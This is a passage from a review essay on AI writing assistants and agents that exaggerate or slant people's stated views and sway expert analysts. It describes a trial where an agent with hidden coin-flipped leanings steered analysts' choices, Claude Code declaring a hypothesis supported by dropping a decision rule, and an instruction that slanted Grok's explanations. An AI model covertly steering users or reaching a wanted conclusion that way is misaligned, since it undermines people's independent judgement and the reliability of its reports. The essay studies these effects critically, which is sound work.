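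Disagreement can also lead people to see bias in individuals. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute much of the difference between how people see themselves and how they see others to the fact that others sometimes reach different judgements. A reader who objects to standardized tests may therefore call the teacher's essay slanted only because she disagrees with it, and find nothing wrong with an equally lopsided essay against the tests.

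### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

People who see more bias in others may be better at detecting it (a higher sensitivity, d′) or just more willing to report it (a lower criterion, c). Only experiments that include unbiased material can show which.

Trouche and colleagues' second experiment provides the data for this calculation. A hit is giving up an invalid answer, and a false alarm is giving up a valid one. The table covers the 86 people in the main analysis, none of whom noticed the switch.

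| Stage | Gave up invalid answer | Gave up valid answer | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for their own answer | 20% | 24% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Judging that argument as a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

People arguing for their own answers could not tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all, and they seldom rejected either. When they thought the argument was a stranger's, they could tell the difference to some extent, but they were also much more willing to reject arguments overall. With so few people, the gain in sensitivity is only just larger than chance might produce, while the fall in their criterion for rejecting an argument is well beyond it. Because they also rejected 43% of their own valid arguments, the higher rejection rate overstates how much their judgement improved.

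Part of the fall in the criterion may be inertia. In the first stage, 78% of these people kept the answer they had given. In the last stage, 58% kept the answer that the researchers had falsely marked as theirs, which meant rejecting their own. They may have been keeping whichever answer was labeled as theirs, more than applying a stricter standard to other people's answers.

Choice blindness experiments could also separate sensitivity from criterion, because they include unaltered choices. If people wrongly disowned 1% of the photographs they really had chosen (an invented figure), noticing 13% of the switches would give a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a very high criterion of about 1.7. That would mean people had a fair amount of information about the switches but were very reluctant to act on it.

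The Argentine experiment gives some support to this reading, because participants were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't object to them. False alarms also occur. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through the wrong movement. However, these findings concern whether people recognize their own choices, not how well they detect bias.

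The bias blind spot studies cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. Pronin and colleagues' surveys didn't measure how biased anyone actually was. Their experiment with pairs analysed only the pairs that had shown the bias, so there were no unbiased opinions for anyone to misjudge as biased. The television experiment had no deliberately slanted version of the coverage, so it can't provide a hit rate. But its two groups saw the same programmes as leaning in opposite directions, so at least one group was wrong about the direction, and greater sensitivity can't explain that error.

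The algorithm experiments fall somewhere in between. Participants were more likely to see the influence of race when they believed an algorithm had made the ratings, but they were no more likely to see the influence of star ratings. This rules out the simplest kind of lower threshold, in which people become readier to see influences of every kind. Participants could still have been readier to suspect racism in particular, whether or not it was there.

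The corrections also don't show whether an algorithm's name improved people's judgement or only lowered their threshold for seeing bias. If participants as a group favoured white hosts, correcting more ratings in favour of Black hosts would reduce the average bias even if the people making the corrections had been no more biased than the rest. A better test would divide participants by whether their own ratings had favoured white hosts. If the algorithm's name improved judgement, people should see more bias mainly in the biased ratings, whereas if it only lowered their threshold, they should see more in the unbiased ratings too.

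A lower threshold for suspecting slant can still help a writer check her own essay, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Pretending that a stranger wrote the essay may therefore be worth trying, even if it makes her no better at telling a slanted essay from a fair one.

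## What outside readers see in text that its writers approved

In Röttger and colleagues' British study, writers approved AI paragraphs that made them seem more extreme to readers than their own paragraphs did. Most writers said they would not want AI to do this, but they edited few of the AI paragraphs and usually preferred them to their own.

In the main study, conducted in the summer of 2025, 1,501 writers each gave an opinion on three proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination, from a list of 100 with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The researchers told writers to edit the AI paragraph "until you feel that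 it reflects your opinion", and then asked which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 63% of the time. Their edits were rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected, and the results were similar with or without the edits.

Another 10,017 people each read ten paragraphs, without any mention of AI, and answered 29 questions about the writing and the person behind it. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more knowledgeable and cheerful, and more likely to be white, educated and well off.

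On average, the AI exaggerated the writers' opinions rather than just bringing out strong opinions they had expressed weakly. Writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves, and readers' impressions matched those answers less well when they read the AI version.

This exaggeration leaves each writer with a paragraph that leans further one way than she does, so the study can show how people respond when an AI misstates their position. It is not quite a slant, though, because it can push supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

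### What one reader could have seen

The readers gave their impressions of individual texts, and the difference appeared when the researchers averaged about 100,000 sets of ratings. Nobody asked the readers whether a paragraph exaggerated its writer's views, and hardly any of them would have seen both versions of the same paragraph, so the result doesn't show that they noticed something the writers had missed.

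Suppose ratings of extremity had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). A shift of 4.5 points would then be less than a fifth of a standard deviation. If one reader rated a writer's AI paragraph and another rated the paragraph she wrote herself, the AI paragraph would get the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A colleague who read only the AI version would have little basis for telling the writer that it overstated her view.

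The study shows that the average of many readers' impressions can reveal a change that writers mostly left uncorrected. It doesn't show that outsiders are better than writers at detecting exaggeration. The writer was in some ways better placed to notice it, because she had both versions in front of her and knew what she thought.

### Missing the exaggeration or accepting it

Writers also rated how far they would tolerate various effects of AI help. About 69% objected to seeming more extreme, and about 45% objected to seeming more moderate. Writers chose the AI version 63% of the time, so in at least 32% of all choices, someone who objected to seeming more extreme must have picked the AI paragraph anyway.

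Some of those people were being consistent, since an average shift of 4.5 points can include many paragraphs that made their writers seem no more extreme, or even more moderate. The rest either didn't notice the exaggeration or noticed it and still thought the paragraph was good enough to use.

Röttger and colleagues think ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because telling people about the exaggeration made no difference. In a second study, 669 new writers did the same task. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the message described two effects that people tend to welcome (clearer, more relevant writing), two that they dislike (seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds), or all four. None of the messages changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

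This evidence is weaker than it looks because the messages described what AI tends to do and didn't show the writer where her own paragraph overstated her view. The teacher, for example, might ask an AI to turn her notes on testing into a paragraph, read the warning, check each sentence and find nothing she disagrees with. She would know that AI can exaggerate, but she wouldn't know that it had done so in her paragraph. She may reasonably decide that the warning is about other people's paragraphs, especially since people find bias harder to see in work that carries their own name. The failed warnings about a biased autocomplete had a similar limitation.

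The groups were also fairly small. With about 160 writers in each and three choices per writer, the study could easily have missed a five-percentage-point drop in the preference for AI text. Some people presumably dismissed the message without thinking about it.

There is still a good case that writers accepted the slant willingly. The researchers asked which version people would use to explain their opinion to someone, and a clear paragraph that slightly overstates the opinion may do that better than a muddled one that gets its strength exactly right. A writer could know that the AI version overstated their opinion by five points and still reasonably choose it. One writer Bhat and colleagues interviewed, for example, was fine with having drifted from a neutral position.

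To decide between the two explanations, the researchers would need to know what writers thought the paragraph conveyed. They could have asked each writer to guess where readers would place her on the 100-point scale after reading each version. Writers who guessed correctly and still chose the AI text would have accepted the exaggeration, while those who expected both versions to give the same impression would have missed it. The researchers asked writers to describe themselves and say which changes they would tolerate, but the methods in the paper do not include this question.

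### What happened when the AI exaggerated less

In a third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the exaggeration. Each of 769 writers received three AI paragraphs based on their bullet points, one from an ordinary system and two from modified systems. For one modified system, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes people seem more extreme, that most people dislike this and that the model should avoid it. The added instructions did not reliably reduce the exaggeration.

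The other system used two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score AI output. The first predicted how strongly readers would think a paragraph supported or opposed the proposal. The second used only the bullet points to predict how readers would have rated the writer's own paragraph. The AI produced several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose score from the first model was closest to the second model's prediction.

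It compared distances from the middle of the scale. If p is a candidate's predicted rating and b is the prediction for the writer's own text, the difference in strength is:

δ = |p − 50| − |b − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate would make the writer seem more extreme. The system calculated each candidate's penalty by multiplying the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative. These weights match the shares of writers who objected to each kind of change. The system then picked the candidate with the smallest penalty. The next table uses invented candidates for a writer whose own text would get a rating of 70.

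| Candidate (invented) | Predicted rating | Difference δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 73 | +3 | 2.1 |
| C | 66 | −4 | 1.8 |

The system would choose C, although B is closer to 70, because people object more to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

The method would not catch every misstatement. A candidate rated 30 is as far from the middle as one rated 70, so it would receive no penalty even though it argues for the other side. An AI working from someone's bullet points will rarely shift a position that much. But ratings of 45 and 55 are also equally far from the middle, so the system could turn a mild opponent into a mild supporter without penalty. It was built to control exaggeration and would need a different formula to control slant.

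The selection worked fairly well for its intended purpose. Ordinary AI paragraphs based on bullet points made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme, and the selected ones 3.4 points, a reduction of 54.6%. But writers strictly preferred the selected paragraphs to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary ones.

The likely reason is that the selected paragraphs also lost some of what people like about AI writing. The AI's boosts to writers' apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and its boost to their apparent knowledge shrank by about 17%. Readers' impressions of how extreme a writer was correlated with their impressions of how confident (0.60) and how clear (0.52) the writer was.

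Röttger and colleagues conclude that people face a trade-off, since the changes they want come with changes they don't want. That seems to describe the text accurately, and it would matter to any developer who trains a model on such choices. But the correlations come from readers' ratings, so they don't show that the writers knew they were making a trade-off. Someone can like how assured a paragraph sounds without realizing that readers will take the assurance for extremism.

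### Changes that people do notice

People do notice some of what AI does to their writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use a chatbot as they liked. In the chatbot group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of the essay.

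The heavy users were much less likely than people without AI to say that the essay was in their own voice. The difference was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a survey answer. The heavy users also said they had been less creative. Their satisfaction with the essay did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

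These people seem to have known that something was missing and accepted the result, which supports the view that writers knowingly make a trade-off. But they could have answered the question about voice without examining the essay, because they knew a chatbot had written much of it.

Their essays also differed in what they argued. Another AI model sorted the essays by position, and the share it classed as neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral (an invented figure), about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

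Abdulhai and colleagues say that such essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. That may be true, but the study randomized only access to the chatbot, not how heavily people used it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write for them, and would have written neutral essays without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem.

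It is also unclear whether the heavy users noticed the neutrality. In the survey, they could comment on how well the essay reflected their "own views and writing style", but the published ratings cover voice, creativity, satisfaction and effort, not views. The teacher might know that an essay doesn't sound like her without noticing that it leaves out half of her argument.

AI made people seem more extreme in the British study, while the American study found neutral essays. The difference probably comes from what the writers gave the AI. The British writers supplied their opinion or their reasons, and the AI made the case for them. Some of the Americans asked the chatbot to write the whole essay, and a chatbot that doesn't know what the user thinks will often present both sides.

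### Small requests and large changes

A writer who asks only for corrections has the least reason to check whether her argument has changed. Abdulhai and colleagues tested such requests on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had three AI models revise each essay and compared these revisions with the students' own, using software that represents a text's meaning as a point in space. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the AI revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

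In one example, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. The researchers asked Claude Haiku to fix the grammar, and it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but added that this was only until the cars could be introduced efficiently. A student skimming the corrected version could easily miss that Haiku had reversed the comparison.

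However, the models in this example also had an expert's comments on how to improve the essay, and many of the comments were about its content. Grammar edits by two of the models changed essays about three times as much with the comments as without them, on one of the paper's measures. The paper also reports large changes after "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. Asking an AI only to fix the grammar is probably safer than these results suggest, though not perfectly safe.

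No student saw the AI's revisions, so the experiment doesn't show what writers would have noticed.

### Edits that favour one side

A study from Oxford and Potsdam found that AI editing introduced value slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for improved versions. The models shifted the texts' positions even when told to preserve their meaning, and different models tended to shift them in the same direction. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), the edits favoured gun control, the legalization of marijuana and feminism, and disfavoured atheism and the death penalty.

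Software judged these positions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made mistakes. They suggest repeating the work with human participants, which would also show whether writers accept the edits. For now, they assume that users would reject an edit only if it reversed their position. The British study gives this assumption some support, since writers there did not edit more than three-quarters of the AI paragraphs.

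If writers do let small shifts through, the effects could build up as people read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a mathematical model in which opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People repeatedly update their opinion by mixing their original view, which has weight λ, with the posts they see, which have weight 1 − λ. Before anyone sees a post, an AI moves it part of the way toward a fixed position, ν. If m is the share of the original distance that remains, a post expressing opinion x becomes:

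f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

When everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of edits multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Suppose that average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.75. A single round of edits raises the average by 0.03. If people give their original view a weight of 0.3, repeated rounds raise it by about 1.9 times that amount, and it settles near 0.51, slightly in favour. The edits add up because people who read shifted posts change their minds a little, and the AI then shifts what they write next.

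In simulations on a real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the initial one. That is probably an extreme case. In the simple formula, the multiplier can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their original view, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of only about a tenth. The simulations also assume that people who use the AI post its version every time. The actual shift in opinion would therefore depend partly on how often writers notice a shift and undo it, which the study didn't measure.

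### Whether readers correct for the AI

Röttger and colleagues' last two studies suggest that readers don't discount text that exaggerates, and so aren't a useful safeguard against it. Both studies used paragraphs from the main study, excluding cases in which the writer had strictly preferred her own version.

In the first experiment, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph and could send any part of the money to its author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times the amount sent and could send some back, so it made sense to send more to an author they trusted more. Readers trusted writers more when they read AI-assisted paragraphs. In the second experiment, 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI's versions that changed readers' impressions of the writer more were also more persuasive.

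That second result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured distortion by averaging changes on 20 scales, including clarity and knowledge. A "highly distorted" paragraph may mainly have been much better written than the original. An AI can improve clumsy writing the most, and the improved paragraphs may persuade people because they are clearer. Readers did not penalize the AI versions for misrepresenting their writers, but they could hardly have done so, because they knew neither the writers' real opinions nor that an AI was involved.

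Outside readers may also use AI themselves. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok adds background to other people's posts. They used X's published instructions to generate explanations for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, then had another AI model classify 1,170 statements from these explanations by their stance toward the post. Of the statements about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post and 10% opposed it. Of those about posts opposing abortion rights, most backed the post and 4% opposed it.

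When the researchers removed a single instruction, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the gap in support between the two sets of posts shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 4. The posts were the same, so the instruction must have caused most of the gap, rather than any difference in how easy the posts were to support with facts. The posts were all about abortion and dated from 2016, and the feature may behave differently on other subjects. A reader who relied on it to judge one of these posts would still have been given a slant that neither she nor the post's writer had chosen.

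## Expert analysts and agents with a hidden lean

Experts check an AI's work for mistakes more carefully than other people do, but work can be slanted without containing mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals taking a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. All used the same AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing and running code. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

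That habit protects an analysis from errors, but if two methods are both sound and the agent favours one, an expert who examines the code will find nothing to correct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a randomized trial it published in October 2026. A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent favoured, and the professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

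### The trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative. All of them practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of something. The cooperative offered its members a farm advice service, and about 40% had signed up, according to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board thought the service worth expanding if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to estimate the gain and then recommend rolling the service out, discontinuing it or trying it for another year.

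To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four decisions, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each decision.

| Decision | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
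| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much farms changed after enrolling with how much other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for known differences between them. The choice between these methods is mostly technical, but the choice of weighting also involves values. The board learns about the cooperative's total output if farms are weighted by production, and more about the typical member if every farm counts equally.

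The agent was Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. For each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent leaned toward. Hidden instructions told it to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

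The agent told the analysts which option it preferred, but they couldn't see that it would have argued just as hard for the other one. A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each decision, so the same agent might favour one choice that raised the estimate and another that lowered it. As a result, there was often no overall tilt for or against the service for an analyst to notice.

### How often the coin decided

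If the agent had no influence, analysts would have matched the coin about half the time. To measure the influence, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative:

effect = P(chooses A | agent leans A) − P(chooses A | agent leans B)

With 86% agreement on both sides, this is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and the coin matched it by chance half the time.

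According to the German trade site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions, so there was usually no stated view for it to overturn. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, however, the analyst had already taken a side. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The paper reports a difference of 53 points. The percentages are consistent with 12 switches in 20 cases and 1 in 18. These numbers are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two decisions. The analyst replied,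 "Okay, let use you recomendation."

Having a view helped somewhat. Assuming all 50 analysts made all four decisions, those without a stated position went with the agent almost 90% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had taken the opposite side. But analysts chose for themselves whether to take a side early, and those who did may already have felt more strongly about the decision.

More experienced analysts don't seem to have been harder to sway. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a sizeable difference, and self-rated skill hardly varied, since 90% called themselves proficient or expert. The trial also had no beginners, so it shows that people with professional training followed the agent, but not whether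 they did so less than others would have.

The analysts knew the statistics but not the farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, points out that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to take the agent's advice. Someone who has run a farm may well have a firm view on whether yield per hectare matters more than yield per unit of cost.

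The 86% might not carry over fully to ordinary work for two other reasons. The agent was instructed to take a side on every decision, and an ordinary agent might not do so as consistently. The case was also fictional, and analysts might have argued more if their choice could end a real service. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but an effect this large probably doesn't depend on how they chose to analyse it.

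### From four small choices to one recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it leaned toward rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it leaned toward discontinuing it. The paper estimates the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. A trial this size would miss a real 17-point effect more often than it would detect it, so the result doesn't show that analysts chose their recommendations independently of the agent's lean. The lean also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was even weaker (p = 0.110).

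By that stage there was less left to decide. Each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. To use invented figures, suppose the most favourable set of choices gives a gain of 8% and each less favourable choice lowers it by two points. An analyst who makes one less favourable choice gets 6% and recommends expanding the service, while an analyst who makes three gets 2% and recommends ending it. The agent could therefore determine the recommendation by influencing these choices, without saying anything about the recommendation itself.

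In an exploratory analysis, the researchers predicted each analyst's recommendation from the leans on the four decisions alone and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% covers only analysts who recommended rolling the service out or discontinuing it, not those who wanted a trial year, and a prediction based on so few people can look more accurate than it would be with new ones. The result still fits the arithmetic, which implies that analysts who tried to protect their independence by thinking hard about the final recommendation would have started too late.

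### Remembering the decision but not what decided it

In a survey after the task, analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversation with the agent. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to 新智元, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own.

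An analyst can therefore remember correctly what she chose and still give a misleading account of why. Suppose she writes that she used yield per hectare because it is the standard measure in farming. That may be a good reason, and she may sincerely believe it. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have used yield per unit of cost and written that farmers care about costs. Her answer justifies the measure without explaining why she picked it over another defensible one.

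However, some of these answers may be incomplete rather than wrong. If the agent's argument persuaded an analyst, it really was her reason, and she left out only where it came from and that she had heard just one side. The survey asked analysts to justify a choice, and people justifying a statistical method don't usually say who suggested it. Some analysts who omitted the agent may have remembered its role, while others may have forgotten it, as people often do when they put an AI's idea into their own words.

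The 77% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Difference-in-differences has a limited number of standard arguments in its favor, and an analyst who chose it would probably give one of them even if no agent had mentioned it. The near-verbatim answers are better evidence of borrowing. Researchers could estimate how much of the rest was borrowed by checking how often analysts who chose the same option against their agent's advice gave the same arguments.

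The analysts' confidence was not a useful warning sign either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake one's professional reputation), those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, while those who had gone against it at least once averaged 73.

Wright reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. The coin flip is enough to show that the lean changed people's choices, but every participant worked with an agent that had an assigned lean. The trial therefore can't provide a false-alarm rate or show whether analysts would have described an ordinary agent's influence differently.

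### Was following the agent a mistake?

The analysts have a reasonable defence. Both options were sound, the agent was honest, and there was no correct answer. Researchers usually measure overreliance by counting the cases in which people accept wrong advice, and by that standard the analysts did nothing wrong. An analyst with an hour to spare might sensibly take a capable colleague's advice on such a choice and save her attention for finding errors.

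The agent also seemed to prevent errors. Another 11 analysts worked without AI, and six of them made serious mistakes in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who had the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. But 新智元 reports that these 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, and 11 people are too few for a precise comparison.

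The defence is weak because advice is useful only if it depends on which option is better. Suppose a colleague recommends yield per hectare because she has looked at the cooperative's needs. If those needs had been different, she might have recommended something else, so the analyst learns something from her advice. In the trial, the agent's preference depended only on the coin, unless the data clearly ruled an option out. The analysts could still learn from the agent's arguments, but not from which arguments it chose to make. Their trust in the agent was misplaced, but they weren't careless, because they had no way of knowing how its preference was set.

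The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An analyst who heard both cases and then followed the agent would have made her own choice in a way that most of these analysts did not. This also matters to the board, which pays for an analyst's judgement and sees only the report with her name on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter."

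### Many analysts with the same agent

In the trial, the coin flips pushed the analysts' choices in different directions. Outside the laboratory, many analysts use the same few models, so the models' leans would not cancel out. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean.

Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly and independently on each of the four decisions. One analyst in 16, or about 6%, would then make any particular combination of choices. If they all used an agent with the same leans and followed it as often as the participants did, the share making all four of its choices would be 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81, or about 55%. A board that asked ten analysts for separate opinions might find that five or six made identical choices and take the agreement as strong confirmation.

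Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If n analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten analysts and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the result is 1.8, so the ten opinions the board paid for would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Each analyst's choices could be defensible, and a reviewer who examined the reports one at a time would find nothing wrong. Wright quotes the paper's warning that "apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment."

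Agents do not always make the same choices, though. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents working alone on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

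This is a counterexample to the idea that AI must make analysis uniform, but it measures something different from the 91%. An agent that tries 50 models will show a lot of variety even if it would always recommend the same one when asked to choose between two. The two agents also showed signs of shared habits. When they combined several survey questions into a single scale, both departed from the human teams in the same direction.

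Alizadeh and colleagues also found the agents easiest to steer at the last step, when they drew conclusions from their estimates. Telling an agent that the researcher opposed immigration changed its methods but not its overall estimates or conclusions. Telling Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. Claude Code did this by leaving out the rule that linked estimates to conclusions.

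That looks like the opposite of the Anthropic trial, where the agent had most influence on the early choices. The board's threshold probably explains the difference. When a fixed rule turns the estimate into a recommendation, an agent can change the recommendation mainly by changing the estimate, but without such a rule it can leave the estimate alone and change what people conclude from it. So an expert looking for slant would need to check both the choices behind a number and the conclusion drawn from it.

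### Experts who deny being influenced

Professionals overlooked influences on their judgement long before they had AI agents. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment that Northcraft and Neale published in 1987. They asked estate agents and students to value a property, giving them its details but varying the listing price. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet their valuations shifted toward the listing price as much as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

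Experience seems to have given the estate agents a better explanation of their valuations without making the valuations more independent of the listing price. But the estate agents also had more reason than the students to deny the price's influence, because they are supposed to be able to value a house without it. Some may have known that they used it and preferred not to say so. The analysts in the Anthropic trial differ from the estate agents because leaving the AI agent out of an explanation isn't the same as denying its influence.

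Requarth argues that spotting a wrong suggestion and noticing that one's view of a problem has shifted are separate skills, and that expertise mainly provides the first. In one of his other examples, German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence leaned toward the number they had rolled. In another, a study of people solving law-school admission questions with ChatGPT, those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

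These examples support the distinction, but none of them involved experts using AI on contested questions in their own field. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet followed scientists over time to look for unnoticed shifts in their thinking. The Anthropic trial came later and is closer to such a study than the earlier work, but it lasted about an hour and concerned an unfamiliar industry.

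### When people help to build the agent

We might expect a person who helps design an agent to know its leanings better than someone who only uses it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped create agents to represent their household energy preferences. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and an AI model turned the answers into a description for the agent to follow. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered some energy questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers clearly differed, they revised the description and could test it again.

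Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios, such as whether to slow the charging of electric cars when wind and solar power run low. This let Fell check the agents without relying on participants' opinions of them. Agreement between participants and their agents on which side to take ranged from almost none to complete. Even so, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. They had not seen its answers to the new questions, so they were judging it mainly by the interview, where they could correct its mistakes.

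The agents also shared tendencies. They never chose the neutral option, though some people did, and they gave strong answers more often than people did. On slower car charging, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. A participant who saw only her own agent could not have detected this slant, just as the students who each wrote a single career plan could not have detected theirs.

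Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. One had supported cheaper electricity at certain times of day for people on benefits, partly because it might stop them watching television all day. When the agent pointed out that it can be hard for these households to change when they use power, the participant said that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want." The agent may have expressed a concern the participant already had, or it may have changed their mind. In either case, the participant would say yes if asked whether the agent represented them.

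Fell argues that taking part acted as an "overtrust engine". People saw the agent improve, felt some ownership of it and may have taken general statements for personal ones. This is plausible, and it resembles how writers feel in control because they can edit an assistant's suggestions. But the study is weak evidence that participation raised trust. No group received a ready-made agent, and most participants were already positive about being represented by an agent before they began refining theirs. With 12 participants, Fell ran no statistical tests.

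It is also uncertain how much of the trust was excessive. Most participants had no settled views on these subjects, and Fell notes that people can answer the same question differently even a short time later. Some of the disagreement between a person and their agent may therefore have come from the person's own inconsistency. In a stronger study, researchers would ask everyone the new questions twice to measure that inconsistency. They would also build every agent from the same kind of survey and let a random half of the participants refine theirs. If helping to refine an agent creates overtrust, that half should rate their agents more highly even when the agents predict their answers no better.

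## What user ratings tell a developer about slant

Most people who helped build their own energy agents approved of them, so a developer who relied on that approval would never have learned that the agents shared a slant. Developers collect such approval from many users and train on some of it, so a slant that people miss today can carry over into the next version of an assistant.

### From an impression to a changed model

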